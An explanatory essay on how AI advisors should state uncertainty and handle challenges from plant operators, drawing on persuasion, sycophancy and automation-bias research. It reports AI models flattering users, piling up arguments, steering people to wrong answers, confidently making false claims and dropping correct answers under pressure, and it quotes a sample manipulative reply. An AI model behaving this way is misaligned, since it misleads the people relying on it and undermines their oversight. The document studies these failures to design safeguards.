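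Abstaining therefore changes how much weight people give to the advice an advisor does offer. If an advisor in a plant stays quiet about routine alarms, a confident operator might be more willing to listen when it recommends a bypass, even if its judgment about bypasses is no better than before. A less confident operator might be less willing. The experiment was a 15-minute online study of financial choices, which are very different from decisions in a control room. But its silences were random and still affected how people responded to advice, so managers can't take higher acceptance as proof that an advisor is choosing its silences well.

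A bare "No advice available" also wastes information. An advisor that can't determine whether the sensor or the vessel is at fault can still list the readings, explain what is missing and suggest a test. The plant should log abstentions with the recommendations, so that engineers can see which trips the advisor gives no advice on.

### What a statement of uncertainty should contain

The experiments suggest that the operator needs to know what the doubt is about and what to do about it, so a general expression of doubt isn't enough. The advisor could give the probability of a stated event, the basis for that probability, the readings in doubt, the strongest alternative explanation and a check that would resolve the doubt. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, so the support for it comes from separate pieces of evidence.

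A stated probability should refer to a claim that someone can later check. "95% confident in a bypass" could mean that the sensor is faulty, that the bypass will save the batch or that the risk is acceptable. "There is a 95% chance that the sensor reads at least 10 degrees too high" has one meaning, and a technician can test it. The plant can then include the result when it calculates a Brier score.

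A number also avoids the problem that "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" may have different effects. But asking a language model to rate its own certainty is a poor way to get that number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a small model on cases where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. It would be better to calculate the probability from plant records and engineers' estimates, and to correct it if the advisor has usually been right only 80% of the time when it stated 95%.

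Stating the basis for a confidence figure lets the operator check the figure and notice if it leaves something out. Sánchez argues for what he calls receipts, which link each claim to evidence that someone else can open and verify. He describes a working session in which Claude Fable 5 presented accurate tables together with three false claims about how his study worked, all in the same confident tone. This was a single incident, but an operator could easily trust a wrong diagnosis because the temperatures beside it are correct. The result from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is a reason not to expect too much from stating the basis, since an explanation of uncertainty may not change what people do unless they use it to check something.

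When the advisor names the doubtful readings, the operator knows where to look. The message should name the instrument and explain the problem in a sentence, because coloured marks on words or relations can have the wrong effect. The operator may also know something the advisor doesn't, such as that a contractor moved a thermometer last month.

Stating the strongest alternative helps the advisor as well as the operator. Michael and colleagues note that asking people why they might be wrong is one of the better ways to reduce their overconfidence, and suggest something similar might work for language models. In their life-expectancy task, stated confidence followed the real probability much more closely in models trained to reason step by step (a correlation of 0.94) than in the others (0.48). This is a good reason to have the advisor write down the alternative before it settles on a probability,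 though it doesn't prove that considering alternatives caused the improvement.

The check is probably the most important element, because it gives the operator a way to act on the doubt. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could recognise a doubtful answer but couldn't improve on it. The message should state what each result of the check would mean, since otherwise the operator may treat it as a formality before a bypass.

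### Doubt about the plant and doubt about the consequences

An advisor can be nearly certain what is wrong and still have little idea what will happen if the operator acts. Suppose it is 97% sure that a high temperature reading comes from a faulty sensor, which leaves a 3% chance that the reactor is really overheating. If the reactor is overheating and the operator restarts the feed during a bypass, the chance of a serious accident might be one in two or one in fifty, depending on how fast the temperature rises and how well the other protections work. With the same 97% confidence in the diagnosis, the overall risk from the bypass would be 0.03 × 0.5 = 1.5% in the first case and 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.06% in the second.

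Different people can reduce these two doubts. A technician can test whether the sensor works, but that test won't show how quickly an overheating vessel would get out of control. The operator may be able to find that out from a process engineer or a simulator. If the advisor combines both doubts into one confidence figure, the operator may send for the wrong person. The operator and the supervisor also need both figures to judge how confident they should be before a bypass.

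### Operators under time pressure

A control room manager might object that an operator facing a dozen alarms needs one clear instruction, not an explanation of uncertainty. The objection has some merit. The burden that Wolczynski and colleagues measured came from judging advice, and more material means more to judge. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations also made readers more confident, so a careful account of uncertainty could backfire simply by being long.

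An advisor can give a clear instruction even when it is unsure of the diagnosis. "Leave the feed off and the cooling on" is sensible whether the sensor is broken or the vessel is overheating. The message should open with that instruction, then give the probability, and put the rest below for whoever has time to read it. The supervisor should read the whole message before approving a bypass.

The less time the operator has, the more cautious the instruction should be. If a hazard develops in seconds, the automatic trip must handle it, because no operator could read advice and act on it in time. When an operator is considering a bypass, however, the feed has already stopped, and the pressure to hurry comes mainly from lost production and a potentially difficult restart. Both matter, but "Request a bypass now" would save the operator very little time compared with "Test the sensor first", and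 it would hide the possibility that the vessel is overheating.

### The reactor message

The evidence table for the reactor had four ratios, which multiply to 30 × 1.5 × 3 × 0.5 = 67.5 in favour of a faulty sensor. Suppose again that 30% of trips are false alarms, and that all of those come from faulty sensors. The odds of a fault before looking at the evidence are then 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43 to 1. Multiplying by 67.5 gives odds of about 29 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. (This treats the four observations as independent once the true state of the reactor is known.)

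Most of that confidence comes from the sudden jump in the reading. If real overheating produced such jumps more often than the engineers thought, so that the ratio was 5 instead of 30, the probability would be 83%. An advisor that didn't know about the cooling coil and used a ratio of 9 instead of 1.5 for the second thermometer would arrive at 99.4%.

Suppose a new test detects 95% of faulty sensors and wrongly fails 2% of good ones. The probability of a fault would rise to 99.9% if the sensor failed the test and fall to about 60% if it passed.

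The advisor could then write:

> We recommend leaving the feed off and the cooling on, and having a technician test the temperature sensor before anyone requests a bypass. There is about a 97% chance that the sensor reads at least 10 degrees too high, based on the plant's record of false alarms and the four observations in the table. This estimate depends mainly on the reading having risen 16 degrees in three seconds, and would be 83% if real overheating causes such jumps more often than we assume. The second thermometer shows 163 °C, but it sits beside the cooling coil and may miss overheating elsewhere. The main alternative is that the sensor, which passed a test two weeks ago, is right and the vessel is overheating away from the coil. The chance of a fault would rise to 99.9% if the sensor fails a new test and fall to 60% if it passes. We do not know how fast the temperature would rise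 if the feed restarted in an overheating vessel, and recommend asking the process engineer.

An operator would be least likely to guess the 60% figure. Someone who had read "97%" might see a passed test as a nuisance and ask for the bypass anyway, even though after that result the chance that the vessel was overheating would be 40%.

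## What happens when the operator questions the advice

An operator who doubts the message about the sensor can write back, and the advisor will answer. When the advisor can send only a single recommendation, it has to anticipate the operator's doubts. In a dialogue the operator states them, so the advisor can answer each one, add facts it left out before, or repeat its case in new words.

Questioning advice ought to make it safer, because people usually find the weak point in an argument by asking questions. This works only if the system's reply depends on the evidence, so that its advice changes only when an objection is sound. Researchers have found that language models sometimes defend wrong answers against good objections and abandon right answers in response to bad ones.

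### Defending the first answer

In the best-known example, described by Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, researchers followed 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants as they used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. When consultants questioned a suggestion, GPT-4 first added statistics that supported its original conclusion. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the conclusion. As the questions continued, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and attempts at rapport. The researchers named this "persuasion bombing" in their paper, "GenAI as a Power Persuader".

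In *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 may be only those who tried to check GPT-4's answers. All of them worked on the same business case with a model from 2023. Downes (2026) doubts that the case had a correct answer, and without one it is hard to say that GPT-4 should have backed down. Some consultants asked GPT-4 for further justification, so a reply full of arguments was roughly what they had requested. The study is good evidence that these tactics occur, but much weaker evidence of how often they lead people to accept a wrong answer.

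### More information, faster

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that directly measured the effect of newer models on people, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

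| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement, compared with a neutral chat | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

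Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

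Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. The limit changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't be used to tell which mattered more, and nobody varied the number of claims alone. But the volume of claims is a plausible explanation, and it fits the first stage of the BCG pattern. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes GPT-4 giving consultants large amounts of data they had not requested.

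At the reactor, an operator who asked six questions and got replies of 294 words each would have to read nearly 1,800 words, but only a handful of facts bear on the decision. The advisor could fill the space by restating them. "The reading rose more than five degrees a second", "no reaction in this vessel heats that fast" and "the trend shows a step, not a curve" are three claims about one observation. In the evidence table, that observation multiplied the odds of a sensor fault by 30, giving final odds of 29 to 1. An operator who counted it twice would get odds of about 870 to 1, enough to meet even a 99.6% threshold for an override. The apparent chance of overheating would fall from about 1 in 30 to about 1 in 870 without any new evidence.

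These effects may be smaller outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that nothing comparable has appeared in real political life. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that few people would spend 14 minutes on such a conversation unless they were paid. That matters less in a control room, where operators read the advisor's messages as part of their job. Knowledge of the subject reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders only a little, from 7.0 points among less-informed participants to 5.4 among the better informed.

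The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. That is somewhat reassuring in politics, but an operator may request a bypass within minutes of the conversation. The fourth experiment tested an immediate action, giving part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers did.

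### Right and wrong answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used quiz questions with two possible answers. Unlike policy opinions, these questions can show whether persuasion made people more accurate. Participants earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. On each question, the researchers told the persuader whether to argue for the right or wrong answer.

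| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised that score more than human persuaders did when steering people to right answers, and lowered it more when steering them to wrong ones. The researchers had warned participants that their partner's input might not be helpful. Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank by about one point per question during the quiz, apparently as people learned to discount its advice. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive than humans overall but was still better at steering people to wrong answers.

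*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,996 Americans who discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI model. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote the theories. A plant should give its advisor the same instruction, although the advisor could still mislead by omission.

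### Why people argue less with an AI

Operators can resist a one-sided case by arguing back, but they may be less inclined to do so with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against each participant's view on matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI, and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed in its code, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

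An operator with a reactor to protect has more reason to argue with the advisor than someone discussing exercise, but may still stay quiet. That silence could do harm, because the operator may be withholding a fact that the advisor has no other way to get. The belief that objecting won't change the advice is also mistaken, since many models change their answers very easily.

### Giving way under pressure

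*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measured how often models changed their answers after three rounds of challenge. When the challenger simply repeated the objection, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini corrected 78% of their wrong answers on average, but also gave up 32% of their right ones. Evidence for the objection raised these figures only to 86% and 41%. Seven smaller open models gave up about three quarters of their right answers.

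Newer models seem to vary in how readily they give way when questioned. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, reports that all 15 models tested in a November 2026 study by UNESCO and University College London gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then held 27 similar conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only one of the three gave way.

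The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 308 exam-style cases, along with opinions from imaginary clinicians. GPT-4o gave up 1.4% of its right answers when one physician named a different diagnosis, 22.0% when three did and 24.1% when a hospital committee did. When the same bare disagreement was repeated over ten rounds, GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in 22.7% of the cases it had initially got right.

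The rank of the person disagreeing also mattered. GPT-4o adopted a medical student's differing answer in 2.0% of cases and a specialist's in 12.8%. For Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, the figures were 3.5% and 14.4%. Some deference to specialists is sensible because they are more often right, but an opinion doesn't become better evidence when the same person repeats it.

Challenges that gave reasons had the largest effect, even when the reasons were false. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a justification for each wrong answer and used these to challenge the model. It gave up 31.2% of its right answers, compared with 1.2% when the challenger only named the other answer. When the model had started with a wrong answer, it switched to the right one 93.5% of the time if given a genuine explanation, compared with 19.6% if given only the answer.

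These figures show how much an operator can learn by challenging an advisor. Suppose again that the advisor is right on 160 of 200 recommendations, that there are only two options, and that the operator always argues for the other one. If the advisor responded as GPT-4o did, the results would be:

| What the operator does | Advisor keeps its recommendation | Advisor switches |
|---|---|---|
| Names the other option | 190 times; it was right in 158 (83%) | 10 times; it had been right in 2 (20%) |
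| Argues for the other option with reasons | 113 times; it was right in 110 (98%) | 87 times; it had been right in 50 (57%) |

If the operator asks "Isn't it the vessel?" and the advisor still says it's the sensor, the chance that the advice is right rises only from 80% to 83%. Making the best case for overheating is a much better test, because the chance rises to 98% if the advisor keeps its recommendation. If the advisor switches in response to that case, the original recommendation was still more likely right than wrong, so the operator should send for a technician instead of adopting the new answer.

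Real operators would argue less skilfully than these texts, and they would object more often to bad advice than to good. If they challenged, with reasons, all 40 wrong recommendations and fewer than about 120 of the 160 right ones, the corrections would outnumber the new mistakes. An advisor that never gave way would therefore be worse than one that sometimes gave way wrongly.

Making a model stick to its answer is easy. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o that a clinical guideline supported its answer, the committee's success rate at changing that answer fell from 24.1% to 1.3%, although the model never checked the guideline. They tested this only on right answers, so the same statement might make a model stick to wrong answers just as firmly.

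The type of challenge may partly explain why GPT-4 kept its answer when consultants questioned it, while a later version changed its answer when fictional doctors did. Many consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify a long analysis, which invites more arguments for it. The doctors offered a specific alternative and asked the model to decide again, which makes switching easy. In either case, the form of the challenge can affect the reply as much as the evidence does.

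### What a good reply does

A good reply to a challenge rechecks the evidence, says what changed and what did not, and adds no new pressure.

To recheck the evidence, the advisor should go back to the readings instead of looking for ways to support its earlier message. A plant could have the software rerun the diagnosis in a fresh conversation that contains the readings and any new facts from the operator, but not the first diagnosis, the operator's rank or the number of times the operator objected. The BCG researchers similarly recommend checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI "judge agents" criticise the output.

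If the system says what changed in its advice, the operator can see whether the objection made a difference. The system can avoid adding pressure by leaving out praise, apologies, reminders about the lost batch and arguments the question didn't call for. A limit of about 60 words per reply would help, though the operator should be able to ask for more. Hackenburg and colleagues combined a word limit with a delay, and nobody has tested the limit alone, but making an operator wait 90 seconds for an answer would be hard to justify.

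Suppose the reactor operator reads that there is a 97% chance of a sensor fault and objects that the sensor passed a test two weeks ago. An advisor that defends its first answer at any cost might reply:

> Great catch, and thank you for checking so carefully, but sensors often fail soon after passing a test. The reading rose more than five degrees a second, faster than any reaction in this vessel heats, and the steady pressure confirms that the sensor failed. Every hour offline puts the batch at greater risk.

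One that gives way too easily might reply:

> You're right, and I apologise for the confusion. If the sensor passed its test, the reading is probably correct and the vessel is overheating.

The first reply flatters the operator, presents the jump as two separate facts and brings up the batch. The second drops a 97% estimate because of a fact that the estimate already included. A better reply would be:

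> The estimate already includes that test, which lowers it from 98% to 97%. A sensor can fail within two weeks of passing. Nothing else has changed, and the recommendation is still to test the sensor before anyone requests a bypass.

The operator then mentions that a technician closed the valve to the pressure gauge yesterday. This is new, and it matters. A gauge that is cut off from the vessel will show a steady pressure whatever happens inside, so its ratio in the evidence table drops from 3 to 1. The odds of a sensor fault fall from 29 to 1 to about 9.6 to 1, or 91%, and the chance of overheating nearly triples, from 3% to 9%. The advisor can't see the valve, so it should also say that the new figure depends on the operator's report:

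> If the valve is closed, the steady pressure is not evidence of a sensor fault, and the chance of a fault falls from 97% to 91%. The other three observations are unaffected. The maintenance log should show whether the valve is closed. The recommendation is the same, but the sensor test is now more important.

Finally, the operator writes: "I've run this unit for twenty years. It's the sensor. Just recommend the bypass." Twenty years of experience may well contain useful evidence, but this message doesn't say what it is. The advisor can ask for it without giving way or arguing:

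> The estimate is still 91%, and the recommendation is still to test the sensor first. Have you seen this sensor jump before? If so, a rough date would help find the earlier jump in the plant's records, and finding it could raise the estimate.

If the operator only repeats the demand, the advisor has no reason to write a longer answer or a different one.

Because the evidence table gives the correct estimate after each message, engineers can run this dialogue as a test before the advisor goes into service. They should vary the wording and tone of the objections, as *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) did with 15 styles of user response in its simulated conversations. Some objections should be false. For example, if the operator reports that a valve is closed but the maintenance log shows it is open, the advisor should point out the conflict and ask someone to check the valve before changing the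 estimate.

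## When operators follow advice and when they resist it

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, can lead operators to follow bad advice. Operators can also ignore a machine that is right. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called this "disuse" in 1997 and named false alarms as a common cause, since people stop reacting to an alarm that has often gone off for nothing.

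Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated automation bias in a simulated flight task in 1999. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. These participants did worse at monitoring than those without one. They missed events that the computer did not report (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them (errors of commission).

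The reactor operator would make an error of commission by requesting a bypass only because the message recommends one, when the maintenance log shows that the sensor passed its test. If the operator overlooked a drop in the cooling water because the advisor never mentioned it, that would be an error of omission. Better wording can't prevent errors of omission, because the advisor has made no recommendation in those cases.

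### How often experts follow wrong advice

Doctors sometimes follow wrong advice even in their own specialty. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The main question was whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts changed their answer to this question to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and gave up a right answer in 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. The study reports a 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560), but the 560 include cases where the AI was right, so experts followed wrong advice at a higher rate than this.

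The choice of denominator matters even more in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those the pathologist adopted its error and was less accurate as a result. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the AI's errors. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system can reasonably use the 0.2%, since the AI improved diagnoses more often than it harmed them. A plant should pay more attention to the 10%, because the harm from one wrong bypass could outweigh many small gains.

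People also neglect good advice in trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. Some physicians may have asked it poor questions, but others probably got a good answer and kept a worse one.

### Workload, expertise and blame

In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and traced automation bias to the way people divide their attention. Checking a suggestion takes attention away from other tasks. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), which summarises the review, notes that people are especially likely to skip the check when their mental load is high. An operator with a dozen other alarms on the screen is under that kind of load.

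In *Stuck on Suggestions*, automation bias stayed at about 7% whether or not the experts were under time pressure, but the errors seem to have been larger when they were. Too few cases remained for a proper statistical test, so the difference in error size is tentative.

Expertise helps people spot bad advice, but it can also make them dismiss good advice, as the self-rated experts did in the abstention experiment on personal finance. Experts may also trust an AI on some questions and not on others. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports four studies of investment decisions in which acceptance depended on what the AI advised. The experts thought AI could use explicit knowledge well but were less confident about tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and find hard to put into words. A reactor operator might likewise trust the advisor about a temperature trend but ignore its advice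 about a pump that sounds wrong, which would be sensible as long as the operator is right about what the advisor can do.

Accountability can reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But people often have to answer for a decision only after something has gone wrong, when the advisor's recommendation is already in the log. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with about 73% when an AI had found the bleed.

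Unlike the radiologist, who had ignored a warning, an operator who refuses a bypass is being careful. But if the sensor turns out to be broken, the operator has lost a batch after rejecting a recorded recommendation. An operator who requests the bypass can always point to the advisor. This gives operators an incentive to follow the advice regardless of the state of the reactor. A plant could weaken that incentive by asking for a written reason whenever an operator accepts a recommendation to bypass, as well as when one refuses.

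Refusing advice may also be uncomfortable. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people tended to be less confident when an AI disagreed with them, especially if they rejected its advice. An operator who has just turned down a bypass may therefore be less sure about the next decision, even if the refusal was correct.

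### What people learn from an advisor's record

After several months with an advisor, an operator should have some idea of how good it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use such experience. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time for some students, never for others and, in the first two experiments, half the time for a third group. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the student's own answer.

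Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The table gives the share who switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and final question | Correct answers shown? | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: student confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
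| 3: student confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to discount an advisor that was always wrong. Without that feedback, the advisor's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, students rated the always-wrong advisor as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but followed both about equally.

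The 67% is also a bad result, because the advisor's final answer was always wrong. The students in the third experiment started with a correct answer and were 95% confident in it on average. Those who knew that the advisor had been right four times gave up their correct answer in two cases out of three. They had learned from feedback which advisor to trust, but that didn't help them recognise a good advisor's first mistake. A plant advisor that has diagnosed pumps correctly for a year could mislead an operator about a reactor in the same way.

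When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with one line stating the supposedly correct answer, only 17% of students switched, compared with 42% after a conversation. Students relied heavily on the advisor from the start and relied on it less only after seeing it fail, although the researchers had expected trust to grow as an advisor proved reliable. In a fourth experiment, which included feedback, students trusted AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65%.

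The participants were all psychology students with little at stake, and most advisors aren't instructed to argue for a false answer. Trained operators might resist better. But the students could work out the answers themselves, while an operator can't see inside the vessel.

### Why emergencies provide so little feedback

Jones and colleagues point out that quick feedback is unusual outside a laboratory. People ask for advice mostly about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing errors. Results may arrive late or depend on many other causes, and some questions never get a clear answer.

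This problem is worse when emergencies are rare. By the earlier calculation, a strict operator can act on the advisor's recommendation alone only if the advisor wrongly recommends an override on fewer than about 1 in 580 real alarms. To be 95% confident of that from experience, the plant would need about 1,740 real alarms in a row without a wrong recommendation, since (1 − 1/580)^1,740 is about 0.05. At ten trips a year, seven of them real, that would take about 250 years, and each operator on a rotating shift would see only a fraction of those alarms.

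Outcomes can also mislead the operator. Suppose a restart in an overheating vessel has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a serious accident, the lower of the two earlier figures. Then 49 out of 50 wrong bypasses end without one, and the operator sees the batch survive and concludes that the advice was good. If the operator refuses the bypass, the reactor stays down whether or not the sensor was faulty, so the outcome doesn't show whether the advice was right.

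A plant can get better feedback by checking the diagnosis instead of waiting for the outcome. If the technician's test result always goes back to the operator who made the decision, even after that operator's shift, each trip provides some evidence about the advisor. Ten tests a year still aren't many, so operators have to get most of their practice with wrong advice from simulations.

### Disliked advice and unused advice

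Disliking AI doesn't seem to protect people much from its influence. The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes ran three experiments with more than 1,250 people, who made investments that could win or lose real money. Participants chose an amount to invest, received advice from either a person or an AI, and could then change the amount. Most preferred human advisors but followed AI advice about as much, according to the Russian news report *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"; Antipov, 2026). Those who trusted AI less preferred humans more strongly, but the AI's advice still influenced them as much as it did others.

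An earlier poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), describes what are probably the first two of these experiments. In the first, people moved on average 43% of the way from their own figure to the advisor's. They slightly preferred humans, scoring 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. But people with strong preferences took more advice from the source they preferred, which Musso's 2024 abstract of the same title also reports. An operator with a strong aversion to the advisor might therefore resist its advice.

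A donation experiment seems to point the other way. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest received no advice. People rated the AI as much more convincing, rational and trustworthy than the human advisors. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A modest effect is still possible, since the AI could have reduced donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1.

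Both studies found that human and AI advice had similar effects, but only one found that the advice influenced people's decisions. One possible reason is that an investor may think an advisor knows something useful about which investment will pay, while how much to give away depends mostly on what the giver wants. Another is that the AI donation advisor had no instructions to persuade. It affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never challenged them outright. When it suggested a sum, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90.

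Telling an AI to persuade people appears to make a large difference to its influence. In the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI that outdid professional canvassers was told to raise donations by explaining what the money could achieve. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds tracking the same index, although one was certain to pay more than the other. After talking to a chatbot with instructions to push the inferior fund, only 34% picked the better one, down from 64%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

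Operators' opinions of an advisor are therefore a poor guide to its influence. An operator may follow an advisor they dislike, or admire one without changing what they do. The donation experiment also suggests that users can influence the AI. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, far more than it suggested in conversation. A plant advisor might likewise recommend a sensor test every time engineers query it, but become more willing to suggest a bypass while talking to an operator who wants one.

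### Safeguards for the operator

Operators could record their own judgment before they see the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this kind of design along with others that make people think for themselves. The designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, although people liked them less. But the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* judged first and still gave up 38 right answers. Many of the students who had been 95% confident gave up right answers too. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and others in which AI improved clinicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may not matter much.

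If the control room operator writes down "sensor" or "vessel" and a reason before seeing the advice, the shift supervisor also has at least one opinion that the advisor didn't shape. Writing this down takes less than a minute and seems worth doing even if it prevents few errors.

An advisor can also point out what needs attention without saying what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this with direct recommendations in chess games played by about 300 people, from amateurs to 36 titled masters. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at critical moments. In others, it only flagged the moment as critical. Recommended moves helped more at the time, but afterwards players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Alerts helped less at first but also improved the moves that followed. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommendation from an alert, while weaker players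 got less.

This is encouraging for alerts, because an operator who bypasses a trip must then make further decisions while running the reactor without its protection. An alert such as "The second thermometer sits beside the cooling coil, so check whether it could miss overheating" would keep the operator thinking about the vessel. However, the chess AI's recommendations were highly accurate, so the experiment is weak evidence of how alerts compare with wrong advice. Poulidis and colleagues also note that alerts take time and effort to use. If the vessel may be overheating, the advisor should still say plainly that the feed must stay off.

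A second advisor could help if it makes different mistakes from the first, which is unlikely if both read the same incomplete summary. When advisors disagree, the operator also has to decide which to believe, and experience can be a poor guide. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 people. Participants who had gained experience tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average.

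Suppose one advisor always recommends an immediate bypass, which costs nothing on 99 trips out of 100 and causes £10 million of damage on the other. A second advisor always waits for a sensor test, which costs £20,000 in lost production. The first does better 99% of the time, but it costs an average of £100,000 per trip, five times as much as waiting. An operator could work with both for years without seeing the damaging trip, and so see only evidence in favour of the first.

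Adding a second person isn't a reliable safeguard. In a simulated flight study from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the computer didn't report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events.

A study in a setting close to the reactor gives some support for practice with known errors. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey gave 24 people a diagnostic aid for a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. General instruction about AI may not be enough to protect people from bad advice. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of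 AI literacy training. Those who saw advice with errors planted in half the cases scored about 14 percentage points lower than those who saw error-free advice.

A plant's exercises should therefore use mistakes that its own advisor could make, such as relying on a thermometer in the wrong place or counting one observation twice. They should also include plenty of good advice, because operators who see only planted errors may learn to reject all advice. The instructor can explain each case immediately, which is rarely possible with a real trip.

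### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

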